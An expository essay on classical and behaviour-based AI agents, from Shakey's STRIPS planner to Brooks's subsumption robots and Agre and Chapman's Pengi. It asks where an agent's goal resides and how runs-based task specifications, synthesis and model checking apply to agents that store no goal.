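# Whether agents without stored goals can be specified and verified

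## Where an agent's goal can be found

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. Robots, thermostats and background programs that watch for incoming email are all agents. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, adds that an agent acts "in order to meet its design objectives". These objectives are the designer's, and the agent may or may not hold a record of them.

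Some agents have a *stored goal*, a part of their internal state that describes an outcome and that they consult when choosing actions. A *situated agent* acts mainly on what it currently senses of its surroundings, and many situated agents contain no plan and no description of their purpose. Their designers still want to specify in advance what these agents will accomplish and, if possible, prove that they will accomplish it. To do that, the designers need to know where the goal is if it is not in the agent.

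### The plan-based design

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers expected a robot to store its goal. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), the dominant view was that a robot's control system should consist of a sensing system that turns raw readings into a world model, a planning system, and an execution system.

The best-known robot of this design was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. In *Shakey the Robot*, Nilsson (1984) describes the robot's model of the world as central to its software. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, took a goal written as a logical formula and searched for a sequence of actions that would make the formula true.

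Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, work through a small case. The robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2, and a door joins the two. The goal formula states that some box is in R1. For each action, STRIPS has a precondition, a list of facts that the action makes true and a list of facts that it removes. STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from its model and fails. It then looks for an action whose effects would make the goal provable, and finds "push the box through the door into R1". That action requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, which is not yet true, so this precondition becomes a subgoal. Going through the door into R2 satisfies it. The finished plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it. The goal formula guides the whole search, and without it STRIPS would have no basis for choosing one action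 over another.

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, dates the turn away from this design to around 1984. Shakey and two similar robots, the CART at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse, used the most powerful computers available and still moved extremely slowly. They also needed controlled surroundings. Shakey's laboratory had blocks painted a uniform red, grey or white and lighting that removed nearly all shadows. In some experiments a person secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Shadows that shifted with the sun caused errors in the CART's estimate of its own position. Researchers had assumed they would solve the static case first and then move on to a changing world, but according to Brooks nobody ever extended these robots that far.

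A separate worry was that planning might be too slow. David Chapman's theoretical results of the mid-1980s indicated that even refined planners would be unusable wherever time is short. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) largely credit Chapman with the change of mood.

Brooks and Chapman raised different objections. Brooks found that most of the computing time went into perception and model-building and relatively little into planning, so a faster planner would not have made Shakey much faster. Chapman's results were about the search for a plan, so they would have held even with better cameras. The older design could also handle some unexpected events, because Shakey had a program that monitored the execution of a plan and could repeat or skip parts of it.

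Neither complaint is about stored goals themselves, but the stored goal depended on the rest of the design. STRIPS tested its goal by trying to prove it from the model, and a robot without such a model has little use for a goal formula. When Brooks and others began to build robots that went more directly from sensing to action, they left out the formula.

### Memory, specification and description

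The robot Shakey has a formula in its memory, typed in by an experimenter who wants a box in R1. A visitor watching the robot would say it is fetching a box. The formula, the experimenter's wish and the visitor's description all match, so it is easy to think of "the goal" as one thing, and nobody needs to ask which of the three it is.

A thermostat pulls them apart. In Wooldridge's version, the sensor produces one of two signals, "too cold" or "temperature OK", and the device follows two rules:

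- if too cold, heating on;
- if temperature OK, heating off.

Nothing in Wooldridge's thermostat describes a warm room, so it has no goal in memory. It has no dial, and whatever threshold it uses is fixed in the sensor. A household thermostat with a dial is a harder case, since one could argue that the dial's position is a stored description of the wanted temperature.

An agent's goal can be found in the designer's *task specification*, which states what counts as success. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in lecture slides, list "maintain room temperature" as the thermostat's delegated goal, meaning one that somebody else has given it. Poole and Mackworth similarly write, in the *Agents* section of their textbook, that the thermostat has preferences embedded in it, though it arguably does not know them, and that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer.

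An observer can also supply a goal. Someone who has never met the designer may watch the heater for a day and conclude that it is trying to keep the room warm. Wooldridge and Jennings defend this way of talking by quoting the computer scientist John McCarthy, who held that ascribing wants to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

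However, such descriptions are easy to give. Wooldridge and Jennings also repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that someone wants it to. This description is consistent but pointless, because people already have a simpler account of how a switch works. Since even a light switch can be described as pursuing a goal, being able to describe an agent this way is very weak evidence that the agent stores one.

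The designer and the observer can also disagree about whether the device works. Wooldridge points out that switching on the heater may not warm the room if the door is open. A designer who specified a warm room would then see a failure, while an observer who took the goal to be "run the heater whenever it is cold" would see the device working correctly. The designer's claim that the device keeps the room warm holds only under an *environment assumption*, a statement about the surroundings on which a guarantee about the agent depends. Here, the assumption is that the door stays shut.

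### A robot in a corridor

A thermostat never has to take one action to make another possible, so it is a poor comparison for Shakey. A slightly more complex machine can fetch something.

Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The robot's base is at cell 0 and a sample lies on cell 4. The robot starts at cell 0 with nothing in its gripper. At each moment it goes down the following list and obeys the first rule that applies:

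1. carrying and at base: drop;
2. not carrying and on the sample: pick up;
3. carrying: step left;
4. otherwise: step right.

| Actions | Cell before each action | Carrying? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | no | steps right |
| 5 | 4 | no | picks up the sample |
| 6 to 9 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | yes | steps left |
| 10 | 0 | yes | drops the sample |

The robot has brought the sample from the far end of the corridor to the base in ten actions, using four rules. STRIPS needed a formula, a model and a search to bring a box from the next room. None of the robot's rules describes delivery. The rule for dropping mentions the base only as the robot's current location, and the rule for stepping left doesn't include a reason for going left. "Bring the sample to the base" is how the designer or an observer would describe the robot's goal.

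The robot does not need to remember whether it is carrying something, because it can sense this fact about the world at every moment through a switch in its gripper.

### States, runs and tasks

To prove anything about such a robot, one needs a precise account of what it does. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003) give one in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*. It has these parts:

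- a finite set *E* of environment states, with a starting state *e*₀;
- a finite set *Ac* of actions;
- a transition function τ, which gives the set of states that may follow when the agent performs an action.

In the corridor, a state consists of the robot's cell (one of five) and the sample's location (one of the five cells or the gripper), which makes 30 states. The robot can take four actions: step left, step right, pick up and drop.

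The function τ returns a set because the world may be unpredictable. If the robot's wheels might slip, "step right" from cell 1 gives a set of two states, one with the robot at cell 2 and one with it still at cell 1. If the wheels never slip, the set contains only the first state. An empty set means the action is unavailable. The result may also depend on everything that has happened so far. Laurence and colleagues give the example of an environment in which an agent may not perform the same action twice, so its available actions depend on those it has already performed.

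A *run* is one possible sequence of states and actions:

*e*₀, α₀, *e*₁, α₁, *e*₂, …

The agent chooses each action α, and each later state is one that τ allows. The ten actions in the corridor and the eleven states around them are the beginning of a run.

An agent is then a function *Ag* from runs to actions: given everything that has happened up to now, it returns what to do next. This definition is very generous, since it allows the agent to use its entire history. A *reactive agent* is the special case in which only the latest state matters. Write last(*r*) for the final state of a run *r*. An agent is reactive if, for any two of its possible runs *r* and *r*′,

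last(*r*) = last(*r*′) implies *Ag*(*r*) = *Ag*(*r*′).

A reactive agent always takes the same action in a given state, however it reached that state, so a table with one action for each state describes it completely.

The definition lets a reactive agent use the whole of the current state, which is more than most sensors deliver. Wooldridge therefore adds a function from states to *percepts*, the readings the agent receives. The agent cannot distinguish two states that yield the same percept. In Wooldridge's example, a thermostat cannot distinguish a cold room when John Major is prime minister from a cold room when he is not. The corridor robot has three yes-or-no readings (carrying, at base, on the sample). On its way out, these are the same in cells 1, 2 and 3, so the robot cannot tell how far it has gone, but it still delivers the sample.

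A task specification defines which runs count as successes. Two kinds are common throughout the subject. For an *achievement task*, the designer picks a set *G* of good states, and the agent succeeds if every possible run contains a state in *G*. For a *maintenance task*, the designer picks a set *B* of bad states, and the agent succeeds if no possible run contains a state in *B*. Wooldridge's example of a property that must hold in every run is that a nuclear reactor does not blow up. Laurence and colleagues normally judge runs over a fixed number of actions, equal to the number of states times the number of available actions. For the corridor, this is 30 × 4 = 120.

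Suppose that *G* contains the states in which the sample lies on cell 0. If the wheels never slip, the corridor robot has only one possible run, and that run reaches *G* with the tenth action. This completes the achievement task, whatever happens later, because the definition requires only that a good state occur somewhere in the run. Now suppose that *B* contains the states in which the sample lies on cell 1, 2 or 3, because the designer does not want it left in the way. None of the first eleven states is in *B*, but a maintenance task covers the whole run, so success also depends on the remaining 110 actions.

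Both definitions refer only to runs, not to anything inside the agent. Wooldridge calls two agents behaviourally equivalent in an environment if they have exactly the same possible runs there. A second robot in the corridor might store the formula "the sample is at the base", plan like Shakey, and still choose the same action as the four-rule robot in every situation that arises. The two robots would be equivalent, so they would succeed and fail at the same tasks. The lack of a stored goal therefore doesn't prevent anyone from *specifying* what an agent should do.

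### Synthesis and verification

A designer with a specification still needs a *controller*, which is the rule, circuit or network that turns sensing and internal state into action. One way to get one is *synthesis*, which means constructing the controller automatically from the task specification and a model of the environment. Laurence and colleagues study the underlying yes-or-no question of whether any agent is guaranteed to succeed at a given task in a given environment. They call this the agent design problem, and finding such an agent shows that the answer is yes. The designer has to write down the goal before synthesis can start, but the resulting controller need not contain a copy of it.

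In *verification*, someone already has a controller, perhaps four handwritten rules, and wants to prove that it meets a task specification under stated environment assumptions. The table of ten actions above doesn't prove this, because it covers only a short part of one run, and many runs are possible if the wheels can slip.

*Model checking* is verification by automatic search through all the reachable states of a model. For a maintenance task in the corridor, the program would begin with the starting state, apply the robot's rules, list every state that τ allows next, and repeat this from each listed state until it found no new ones. There are at most 30 states, so a person could do this on paper. The robot passes if no state on the list is in *B*.

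The results of synthesis and verification apply to the model. If the designer wrote τ for wheels that never slip and the real floor is wet, the proof is still correct for the modelled corridor, but it does not cover the real one.

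## Brooks: control built from layers of behaviour

Rodney Brooks, the critic of Shakey's design, began building mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in late 1984. A robot designed like Shakey could not move until it had some version of its sensing, planning and execution systems. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides the program by activity instead. One part keeps the robot from hitting things, another makes it wander and another makes it explore. Each part is a *layer* of control, and the lowest layer can run a robot on its own. Brooks called the design the *subsumption architecture* because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of the layers below it. Gat credits it with setting off a surge of interest in autonomous robots.

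### Machines, wires and timers

A layer consists of small *finite state machines*, each of which is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Brooks gave each machine registers, which hold the latest message from each input wire, and timers that work like alarm clocks. According to *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), a machine in any state can wait for a message or a timer, choose between two next states by testing its registers, or compute a value and then store it or send it out.

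The 1986 robot had a machine called Avoid, which waited until it had received both a force, representing nearby obstacles, and a heading. It combined the two into one direction and, if the result was large enough to matter, sent a command towards the motors. Then it went back to waiting.

The designer fixes the wires between machines in advance. The messages are small numbers, and their meaning depends on how the designer built the sender and the receiver. The machines share no memory and never acknowledge a message, so a new message overwrites an old one. According to Brooks, a machine often sends ten messages for every one the receiver reads.

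A higher layer affects a lower one by tapping into its wires, in one of two ways:

- *inhibition* blocks the messages on a wire for a short time;
- *suppression* blocks them and puts the higher layer's own message in their place.

In most of Brooks's robots the clock ticked every 0.04 seconds, and in the 1990 version of the design each message from a higher layer blocked the lower layer's messages for two ticks. The higher layer therefore had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the lower layer's messages got through again in less than a tenth of a second.

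### Allen's three layers

*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985), an earlier version of the 1986 paper, showed the design controlling a detailed simulation. The physical robot, Allen, then wandered around laboratories and computer rooms. It had sonar range sensors and *odometry*, an estimate of its movement based on its wheels.

Allen's first layer avoids obstacles. It treats every sonar echo as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. If echo *i* comes from direction **u***ᵢ* at distance *dᵢ*, the total force is

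**F** = −*k* Σ **u***ᵢ* / *dᵢ*²,

where *k* sets the strength. A chair one metre away pushes four times as hard as a chair two metres away. When **F** is large enough, the robot moves in its direction. A separate reflex stops the robot if something is right in front of it while it is moving forward. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, and then scurried away. The layer needs no memory beyond its latest readings.

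The second layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds, a timer triggers a new random heading **h**. The layer adds the obstacle force **F** to this heading, and the sum suppresses the direction set by the first layer. The halting reflex is unchanged. The second layer has to store the current heading until the timer triggers a new one.

The third layer uses the sonars to find a distant place that seems reachable, and its desired heading suppresses the random one. The obstacle force still applies, so the robot swerves around people and furniture and drifts off the desired line. The lower layers don't signal these swerves to the third layer, which tracks them through odometry and sends down corrections. Its memory therefore includes the desired heading and the robot's progress.

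### Herbert and the soda can

Jonathan Connell, a member of Brooks's laboratory, programmed a more ambitious robot called Herbert to wander into people's offices, take empty soda cans from their desks and bring them back to its starting point. The machines that controlled Herbert sent one another no messages. Each one read sensors and output a proposed command, and a network with fixed priorities determined which of these commands reached the motors. No machine could store anything for longer than three seconds.

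| What triggers the step | What Herbert does |
|---|---|
| The laser scanner picks up a can-like shape | The wheels line the arm up with the can |
| The wheel sensors show that the body has stopped | The arm starts to move |
| Sensors on the arm locate the can | The arm brings the two fingers to either side of it |
| Something breaks an infrared beam between the fingers | The hand closes |
| The hand has grasped something | The arm pulls back |
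| The gap between the fingers shows that the hand is holding a can | The robot follows its rules for going home |

Every trigger is something Herbert can sense at that moment. The arm starts when the wheels stop, without a message from the program that finds cans. If a person puts a can between the fingers, the hand closes and the arm pulls back just as they would after a search.

Herbert made the return journey without a map or a memory of its route. It had one set of navigation rules for an empty hand and another for a full one, such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". Connell chose the rules so that the second set would retrace the path produced by the first. The corridor robot with four rules used the same method, and the switch in its gripper determined which way it went.

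Brooks reports that Herbert found cans in tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times and navigated reliably for many hours. It performed the whole sequence in one final demonstration. The evidence for the separate abilities is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the complete achievement task. The hardware was fragile, with chips working loose at least every 15 minutes or so on average.

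Observers thought the robot Herbert was planning paths and building maps. Brooks took this as a warning about how easily people credit a robot with internal structure it doesn't have.

### Goals in the wiring

Brooks accepted that robots have goals, and the first requirement in his 1986 paper is that a control system handle several at once, even when they conflict. A robot inspecting a railway should get off the track when it hears a train, even if it has only ten ties left to inspect, and it must keep its balance while doing so. In the subsumption architecture, all the layers work on their own goals at the same time. The designer sets the order of importance through the suppression wiring, which determines which results reach the motors.

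A designer or an observer can describe each layer's purpose afterwards. Brooks's laboratory built two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, in which one layer steered towards moving objects and another avoided collisions. Together, these layers made each car follow its target at a short distance, though no layer was designed to do this. The whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

Brooks rejected complete world models and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed partial models, in which a layer extracts only the aspects of the world it needs. Some readers took him to be against any representation of the world inside a robot, a criticism he called invalid.

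Allen's third layer is a hard case for this position. Brooks writes that it would "select a goal to head towards" and then go there, and it is unclear whether the heading it holds counts as a stored goal.

If Allen swerves around a person while wandering, it continues from its new position with the same random heading, because it had no particular place to reach. If it swerves while heading for a distant place, the third layer measures the swerve and changes the heading to bring the robot back towards that place. The third layer's stored numbers count as a stored goal because they specify where the robot should end up and the layer uses them to choose each movement. The wandering layer's random heading is not a stored goal, because it describes no outcome.

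Allen still has a goal in memory, but in a different form from Shakey's. Shakey's planner could combine its goal formula with other formulas and derive subgoals from it. Allen's goal is a few numbers in a register. They don't record what kind of place the robot should go to or why, and no planner reasons with them, so Brooks could argue that they are not an *explicit* representation. He also stresses that the third layer used the same kind of machines as the reactive layers.

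Maja Matarić programmed a later robot, Toto, to wander through offices and build a map from landmarks such as walls and corridors. Each landmark gets its own small group of machines, linked to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. A person can send Toto to a known landmark by pressing a button, which excites that landmark's group. The excitation spreads from neighbour to neighbour while the network adds up the length of the path. When it reaches the group for Toto's current location, it indicates which way to go. Brooks concluded from Toto that such systems can make plans and have goals without central or symbolic representations. However, the excitation of the landmark's group is still a state inside the robot that specifies a destination and guides its movements.

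### Maes's networks and goals that change

The priorities in Allen's wiring are permanent, which is awkward if a robot should clean the floor in the morning and deliver post in the afternoon. Brooks's *New Approaches to Robotics* describes an alternative, developed by Pattie Maes in Brussels, in which whole behaviours switch on and off as *activation* spreads through a network.

Each behaviour in Maes's network has an activation level, a list of conditions it needs to run, and a list of conditions it is expected to bring about. Behaviours receive activation from the current goals if they would achieve them, and from the current situation if their required conditions already hold. A behaviour that can't run yet passes activation to others that would supply its missing conditions. A behaviour takes control when it can run and its activation level is high enough.

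In the corridor, the goal "sample at base" would feed activation into "drop". Dropping requires the robot to be carrying the sample, so activation would flow on to "pick up", and from there to "step right". This works backwards from the goal, much as STRIPS did, but without writing out a plan. If the designer replaces the goal with "robot at cell 2", activation flows to other behaviours without any rewiring. The drawback is that the robot now has a stored goal, because the network's goals are descriptions of outcomes.

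MIT researchers tried versions of the scheme on real robots. Maes and Brooks used it in a six-legged robot that had to learn when to move each leg. A switch on its belly gave negative feedback when it fell. After about 20 trials per leg, spread over a minute or two, the robot reliably walked with an alternating tripod gait. This showed that activation could coordinate many behaviours, but it did not test changing goals because the robot's objective never changed. Toto comes closer to such a test, because its destination changes at the press of a button. Matarić programmed it in Brooks's Behavior Language, which incorporated Maes's idea. But all of Toto's goals are places, so it never has to weigh one kind of goal against another.

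Brooks writes in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that the Behavior Language translates its programs into ordinary subsumption networks with fixed priorities. A robot can therefore change its goals as it runs even though its wiring stays the same.

### Kirsh on activity without concepts

Brooks believed that his approach could eventually account for human intelligence. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) argued that it would reach a limit long before that. He based his argument on *concepts* rather than on representation in general, since the signals in Brooks's robots already vary with features of the world and might count as representations. An agent with the concept "red" can recognise what several red things have in common and consider whether something else might be red too.

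Kirsh granted that people do a great deal without reasoning from concepts. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can look for a distinctive corner, try a piece and see whether it fits. A correct move never spoils a later one, so they don't need to think ahead. An agent can rely on perception in this way when its surroundings offer enough visible cues and following them doesn't cause irreversible mistakes.

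Many tasks lack such cues. Kirsh lists tasks that involve predicting other agents, preparing for events that the agent cannot sense, using advice given from another point of view, solving problems and creating something new. Someone making tea for guests has to work out how many cups are needed and whether the stack on the tray will stay upright on the way to the parlour. Simpler control systems can then handle the pouring and stirring.

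Kirsh's argument about competing desires bears most directly on goals. He describes a "refrigerator model" in which a creature opens the fridge, and the contents and its internal gauges of hunger and thirst determine what it takes. This works when the creature has few desires and a simple ranking among them. But Kirsh would give up an unappealing breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch, and that choice depends on taste, comfort, diet and much else. He concluded that an agent with many desires has to compare possible states of the world, and that this requires concepts.

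Kirsh's argument is about what is practical. He allows that a designer could work out the right responses and build them into a network, but thinks the network would need a vast number of states. The designer would also have used concepts to work out the responses. So an agent without concepts is possible in principle, if its designer does the reasoning before it is switched on.

Brooks replied to critics in general. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he objected to the argument that researchers should return to symbols because "it can't do X". He argued that nobody faults a medical expert system for being unable to climb mountains, and that elephants are intelligent in ways worth studying even though they don't play chess. He also asked to be allowed to proceed step by step, as researchers working with symbols were. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, he pointed to Toto's predictions and plans,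 and said there was no basis for claiming that either approach would scale up to arbitrary complexity.

Toto answers part of Kirsh's objection, because its map lets it head for places it can't currently sense, but it doesn't answer the part about desires. When several destinations are active at once, Toto goes to the nearest, which is the kind of simple ranking that Kirsh expected to fail.

### Etzioni on whether robots are needed

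Brooks insisted on physical robots, partly because a simulation contains only the difficulties its programmer thought of. In his experience, puzzles that seemed to demand symbolic reasoning tended not to arise for real robots, while perception and action turned out much harder than expected. He also held that symbols inside a machine get their meaning only through a physical connection to the world.

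In his reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni accepts for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denies that robotics is necessary or sufficient for this. He proposes operating systems and databases as environments, partly because software experiments take less money, effort and expertise.

*New Approaches to Robotics* distinguishes between *situated* and *embodied* systems. An airline reservation system is situated, because it responds to a changing world, but not embodied, because it deals with that world only through messages. A paint-spraying robot that repeats a fixed routine is embodied but not situated. Brooks wanted both properties, yet he counted Pengi among the early successes of the new approach, even though it is a program without a body, written by Philip Agre and David Chapman to play a video game.

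Etzioni's position is stronger on the question of where an agent's goal is, because the definitions of runs, tasks and stored goals apply to a program that manages files as well as to Herbert. An operating system in daily use is not a simulation, and a program that deletes the wrong file there really deletes it, so Brooks's warning about simulations doesn't settle the matter. A body matters more for testing a robot, because the surprises then come from sensors, motors and floors.

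### What the designer specifies and what testing shows

In Brooks's method, the designer begins by listing *levels of competence*. The 1986 paper lists eight: avoiding contact with objects, wandering without hitting things, exploring distant places, building a map and planning routes, noticing changes, reasoning about identifiable objects, carrying out plans that change the world, and reasoning about how objects behave. Only the first few correspond to layers in the robot Allen.

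Brooks calls a level an informal specification of a class of behaviours, and each level includes the earlier ones as a subset. Each level therefore narrows the set of acceptable runs. The lowest level is a maintenance task whose bad states are those in which the robot touches something. The list of levels is thus a loose task specification. It is meant to hold in every environment the robot will encounter, but it includes no assumption about which environments those are.

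The designer builds the lowest layer, debugs it thoroughly and never changes it again, then adds the next layer in the same way. From the first day, Brooks tested his robots in the most complex surroundings he intended them for, usually offices where people walked about freely. Testing a robot on a real wet floor can reveal errors that a proof would miss if its model left out the water, but tests cover only the runs that occur.

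Adding layers weakens the assurance further, because a higher layer can suppress messages from the first layer's machines even though the machines themselves stay the same. Testing the first layer alone therefore doesn't show that the finished robot will avoid obstacles. Allen's wandering layer replaced the direction chosen by the avoidance layer, and the robot stayed safe because the designer had added the obstacle force to the new direction. Without that force, only the halting reflex would have prevented collisions.

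Wooldridge and Jennings complained that designs of this kind lack an engineering method. Brooks conceded much of this. He wrote in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that designers have to craft each behaviour's program individually and have no analytic tools for foreseeing conflicts between behaviours. In another paper, he wrote that a designer relies on "expectations without hard proofs". He added that the older approach was in a similar position, because its planners depended on rules of thumb to keep their searches short.

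Brooks named two of the missing methods, verification (which he called *convergence*) and synthesis. In 1991 he expected no progress on synthesis in the near future.

He did suggest an approach to convergence. The designer defines wall-following by a set *S* of allowed sensor readings, such as a range for each of three sonars, instead of by the robot's distance from the wall. For each reading in *S*, the designer considers every state of the world that could have produced it, works out what the robot would do, and checks that every reading that could come next is also in *S*. If the check succeeds and the robot starts with a reading in *S*, its readings stay in *S* for the whole run. The designer does this reasoning in advance, so the robot doesn't have to represent the wall or its own uncertainty.

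The check still depends on knowing which states could produce a reading, and Brooks doubted that designers could model this well. A sonar may measure distance accurately against a test surface in a laboratory, but in a cluttered office its pulse can bounce off one object at an angle and return from another. The robot then reads a distance to something that isn't in front of it.

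## Agre: acting on things as they matter now

Brooks doubted that designers could model a robot's surroundings well enough to prove much about its behaviour. Philip Agre, a doctoral student in the same MIT laboratory, thought the main job was to study how an agent and its surroundings interact. He worked with David Chapman, whose theoretical results had cast doubt on planners, and he began by studying people instead of robots.

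### Order without a plan

In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) argued that everyday life is almost wholly routine. People make breakfast, walk to the subway and drink tea at their desks in much the same way every day. He called these recurring patterns *routines*. He proposed that people decide afresh at each moment what to do, and that their actions are orderly because they bring the same habits to the same surroundings. AI researchers had usually explained this regularity by saying that people first construct a plan, or description of their actions, and then follow it.

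In an interview, Marick and Chapman discuss how this works with cereal bowls. Someone takes a bowl that looks suitable, eats from it, washes it and puts it back on top of the stack. If they usually reach for a bowl near the top, the same few bowls will stay in use and the others will stay at the bottom, although nobody decided on this arrangement.

An agent can decide everything afresh at each moment without redoing all its reasoning, because one moment is usually much like the last. Agre wrote a program that recorded the reasons behind each new conclusion and reused the conclusion whenever the same reasons held again. Its reasoning took the form of an argument, with some rules for proposing actions and others for objecting to them.

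Agre accepted that people make plans, but he thought a plan was one of many things a person might consult in deciding what to do. His account depends on a world in which objects mostly stay where people put them and other people help to keep things in order.

### The parts of Pengi

In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) presented a program that plays the video game Pengo in this way. The player steers a penguin around a board of ice cubes and bees. A bee that gets close enough stings the penguin to death. Penguins and bees can both kick ice cubes, which slide in a straight line and kill any creature they hit. The bees drift towards the penguin, change direction at random every few seconds, and kick a cube at it if they happen to be in the right place. A detailed plan for killing a particular bee therefore goes out of date quickly.

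Pengi has a visual system, a central system and a very simple motor system. The visual system has about twenty *visual operators*. One finds a bee, another checks whether two things are in line, and a third checks whether the space between them is empty. Many operators use *markers*, which work like fingers placed on the screen. Pengi has six markers, and a marker on a moving object moves with it.

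The central system consists of several hundred logic gates and has no memory, so its outputs depend only on its present inputs. Those inputs are the operators' results from the current clock tick and the one before. Some outputs go back to the visual system, where they move markers and trigger new tests. Three wires carry the commands for the joystick and the kick button.

Pengi uses *deictic representation*, which picks things out by their relation to the agent and its current activity, such as "the bee I am attacking", "the ice cube I am kicking" and "the direction I am heading in". A conventional program would instead give each bee a name, such as BEE-34, and record its position. If Pengi turns from one bee to another, the second becomes "the bee I am attacking", and the same gates handle it.

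Agre gives the example of "the cup I am drinking from". The phrase picks out a particular cup only because the drinker keeps putting that cup back on a coaster to the left and reaching for it there. Similarly, a marker in Pengi picks out an object only because circuitry keeps the marker on the right one. This design limits Pengi to attacking one bee at a time. Agre accepted the limit because a creature with a body can only deal with a few things at once anyway.

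The gates choose actions by a form of argument. One patch of circuitry proposes an action, such as moving a marker or kicking, and the action goes ahead unless an objection from another patch stands. The designers can attach a condition to an action or make one action override another. For example, on the first tick Pengi has to find the penguin with an operator it also uses to find bees, so the penguin search overrides the bee search.

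These conflicts over operators were the hardest part of building the central system, because Pengi often has three uses for the same operator at once. Agre and Chapman ranked some uses above others. They let the operator that looks for moving objects run only on alternate ticks, which leaves time to test whatever it finds. Where they couldn't find a good way to share an operator, they gave Pengi two copies of it.

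### One attack, moment by moment

Suppose that a bee and an ice cube are in line, with the cube to the left of the bee, and that the penguin is below the cube and further to the left. Agre describes how Pengi kills the bee:

| What the operators report | What Pengi does |
|---|---|
| No marker is on the penguin | Puts marker 0 on the penguin, where it stays for the rest of the game |
| Marker 2 has found a bee closer to the penguin than the one under marker 1 | Moves marker 1 to the closer bee, which becomes "the bee I am attacking" |
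| A nearby cube is at rest, the space between it and the bee is empty, and the bee isn't about to reach it first | Uses the cube under marker 3 as its weapon |
| The penguin is not in line with the cube | Moves the penguin up |
| The penguin is in line with the cube but not next to it | Moves the penguin right |
| The penguin is next to the cube | Kicks |

Pengi has no step counter, although the table looks like a program with six steps. It keeps checking the conditions throughout the attack, as often as it can get the operators it needs. If the bee flies out of line, the attack stops. If a closer bee turns up, marker 1 moves to it and Pengi deals with that one. It may come back to the first bee later and carry on from wherever the penguin and the cubes then are.

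Sometimes no cube is in line with the bee. Pengi can then kick a cube so that it stops against another, where a second kick will send it into the bee. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) compares this with the four-step plan a planner would write: go to the left side of the cube, kick it, go to the top of it, and kick it again. A program following the plan makes the last kick because it has reached step four, whereas Pengi makes it because a cube is now in line with a bee, however the cube got there.

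Pengi looks ahead using the screen, without a model in which to simulate a kick. An operator can start at a cube, follow the empty space in one direction and put a marker on the first object in the way, which shows where the cube would stop if kicked.

### What Pengi remembers and what its designers decided

The central system has no memory, but Pengi as a whole does, because its markers stay where it puts them. If two games reach exactly the same position with the markers on different bees, Pengi may move differently in each. It is therefore not strictly a reactive agent, whose action depends only on the current state of the environment. The markers also give it a kind of inertia. When play is very fast, Pengi may not have time to check the other bees with marker 2, and one of them can come up behind the penguin and sting it.

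None of these markers is a stored goal. Marker 1 picks out a bee, but nothing in Pengi describes that bee as dead or the game as won. The third layer of Brooks's robot Allen did hold numbers that specified where the robot should end up. The goal of killing bees was part of the task Pengi's designers set themselves, and they chose its wiring to achieve that goal.

According to Agre, Pengi played slightly better than he did and occasionally won. It dropped routines when something better came up, and sometimes combined them in useful ways that he and Chapman hadn't expected. It also did silly things in situations they hadn't yet wired it for. They chose the routines, the deictic categories and the priorities by hand. They also simulated the vision, so the visual operators read the game's internal data instead of an image. Agre expected Pengi to cope with small changes in how the bees flew, but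 a large change would have required new categories, which it could not form. Chapman later wrote *Penguins Can Make Cake* to defend Pengi against a critique by Matthew Ginsberg.

### Plans that need interpreting

A plan can be much less detailed if the agent can act sensibly without one. Agre and Chapman contrast using a plan like a computer program with using it like a message. A simple mechanism carries out each step of a program exactly, so the planner has to spell out everything the mechanism can't determine. An agent that uses a plan like a message interprets it based on what it sees and already knows.

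They tested the second idea on the three-block walk from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. Three people who didn't know the area followed one sentence of directions. The sentence mentioned Essex Street, which had no sign near the junction, and omitted a detour around a fence. It told them to go "left up the hill", which worked because only one hill was visible from there. All three managed the route easily. The test was small, but it is enough to show that a plan can work with most of the details missing.

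Agre and Chapman also filmed pairs of people playing arcade games together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn left at once. That player might wait for a doorway, kill a monster first, or even turn right if that was obviously what the speaker meant. Both players would still regard the instruction as carried out.

This flexibility makes such instructions hard to use as task specifications. Which runs count as successfully following "turn left" depends on the players' shared understanding of the game, so a program that checks runs would need that understanding too.

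Chapman (1990), in *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, built the idea into a program called Sonja. Sonja plays Amazon, a game in which a warrior explores a dungeon. It can play as a competent beginner on its own and can also take advice from a person.

In Chapman's main example, the adviser says "Go in and get the amulet." Three amulets are in view. The nearest is right beside the warrior, but the adviser can't mean that one because it isn't inside the room. Sonja searches the scene, chooses one of the two amulets in the room and heads for the door. A ghost is in the way, so Sonja kills it with throwing stars and then starts attacking a demon. The adviser now says "Use a knife." In this game a knife can force a lock or kill a monster. There is no door to open, so Sonja throws the knife at the demon.

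Sonja can also reject instructions that make no sense in the situation. Chapman notes that Sonja would have done fine in this scene without advice, so the example shows that it can interpret instructions but not that instructions improve its play.

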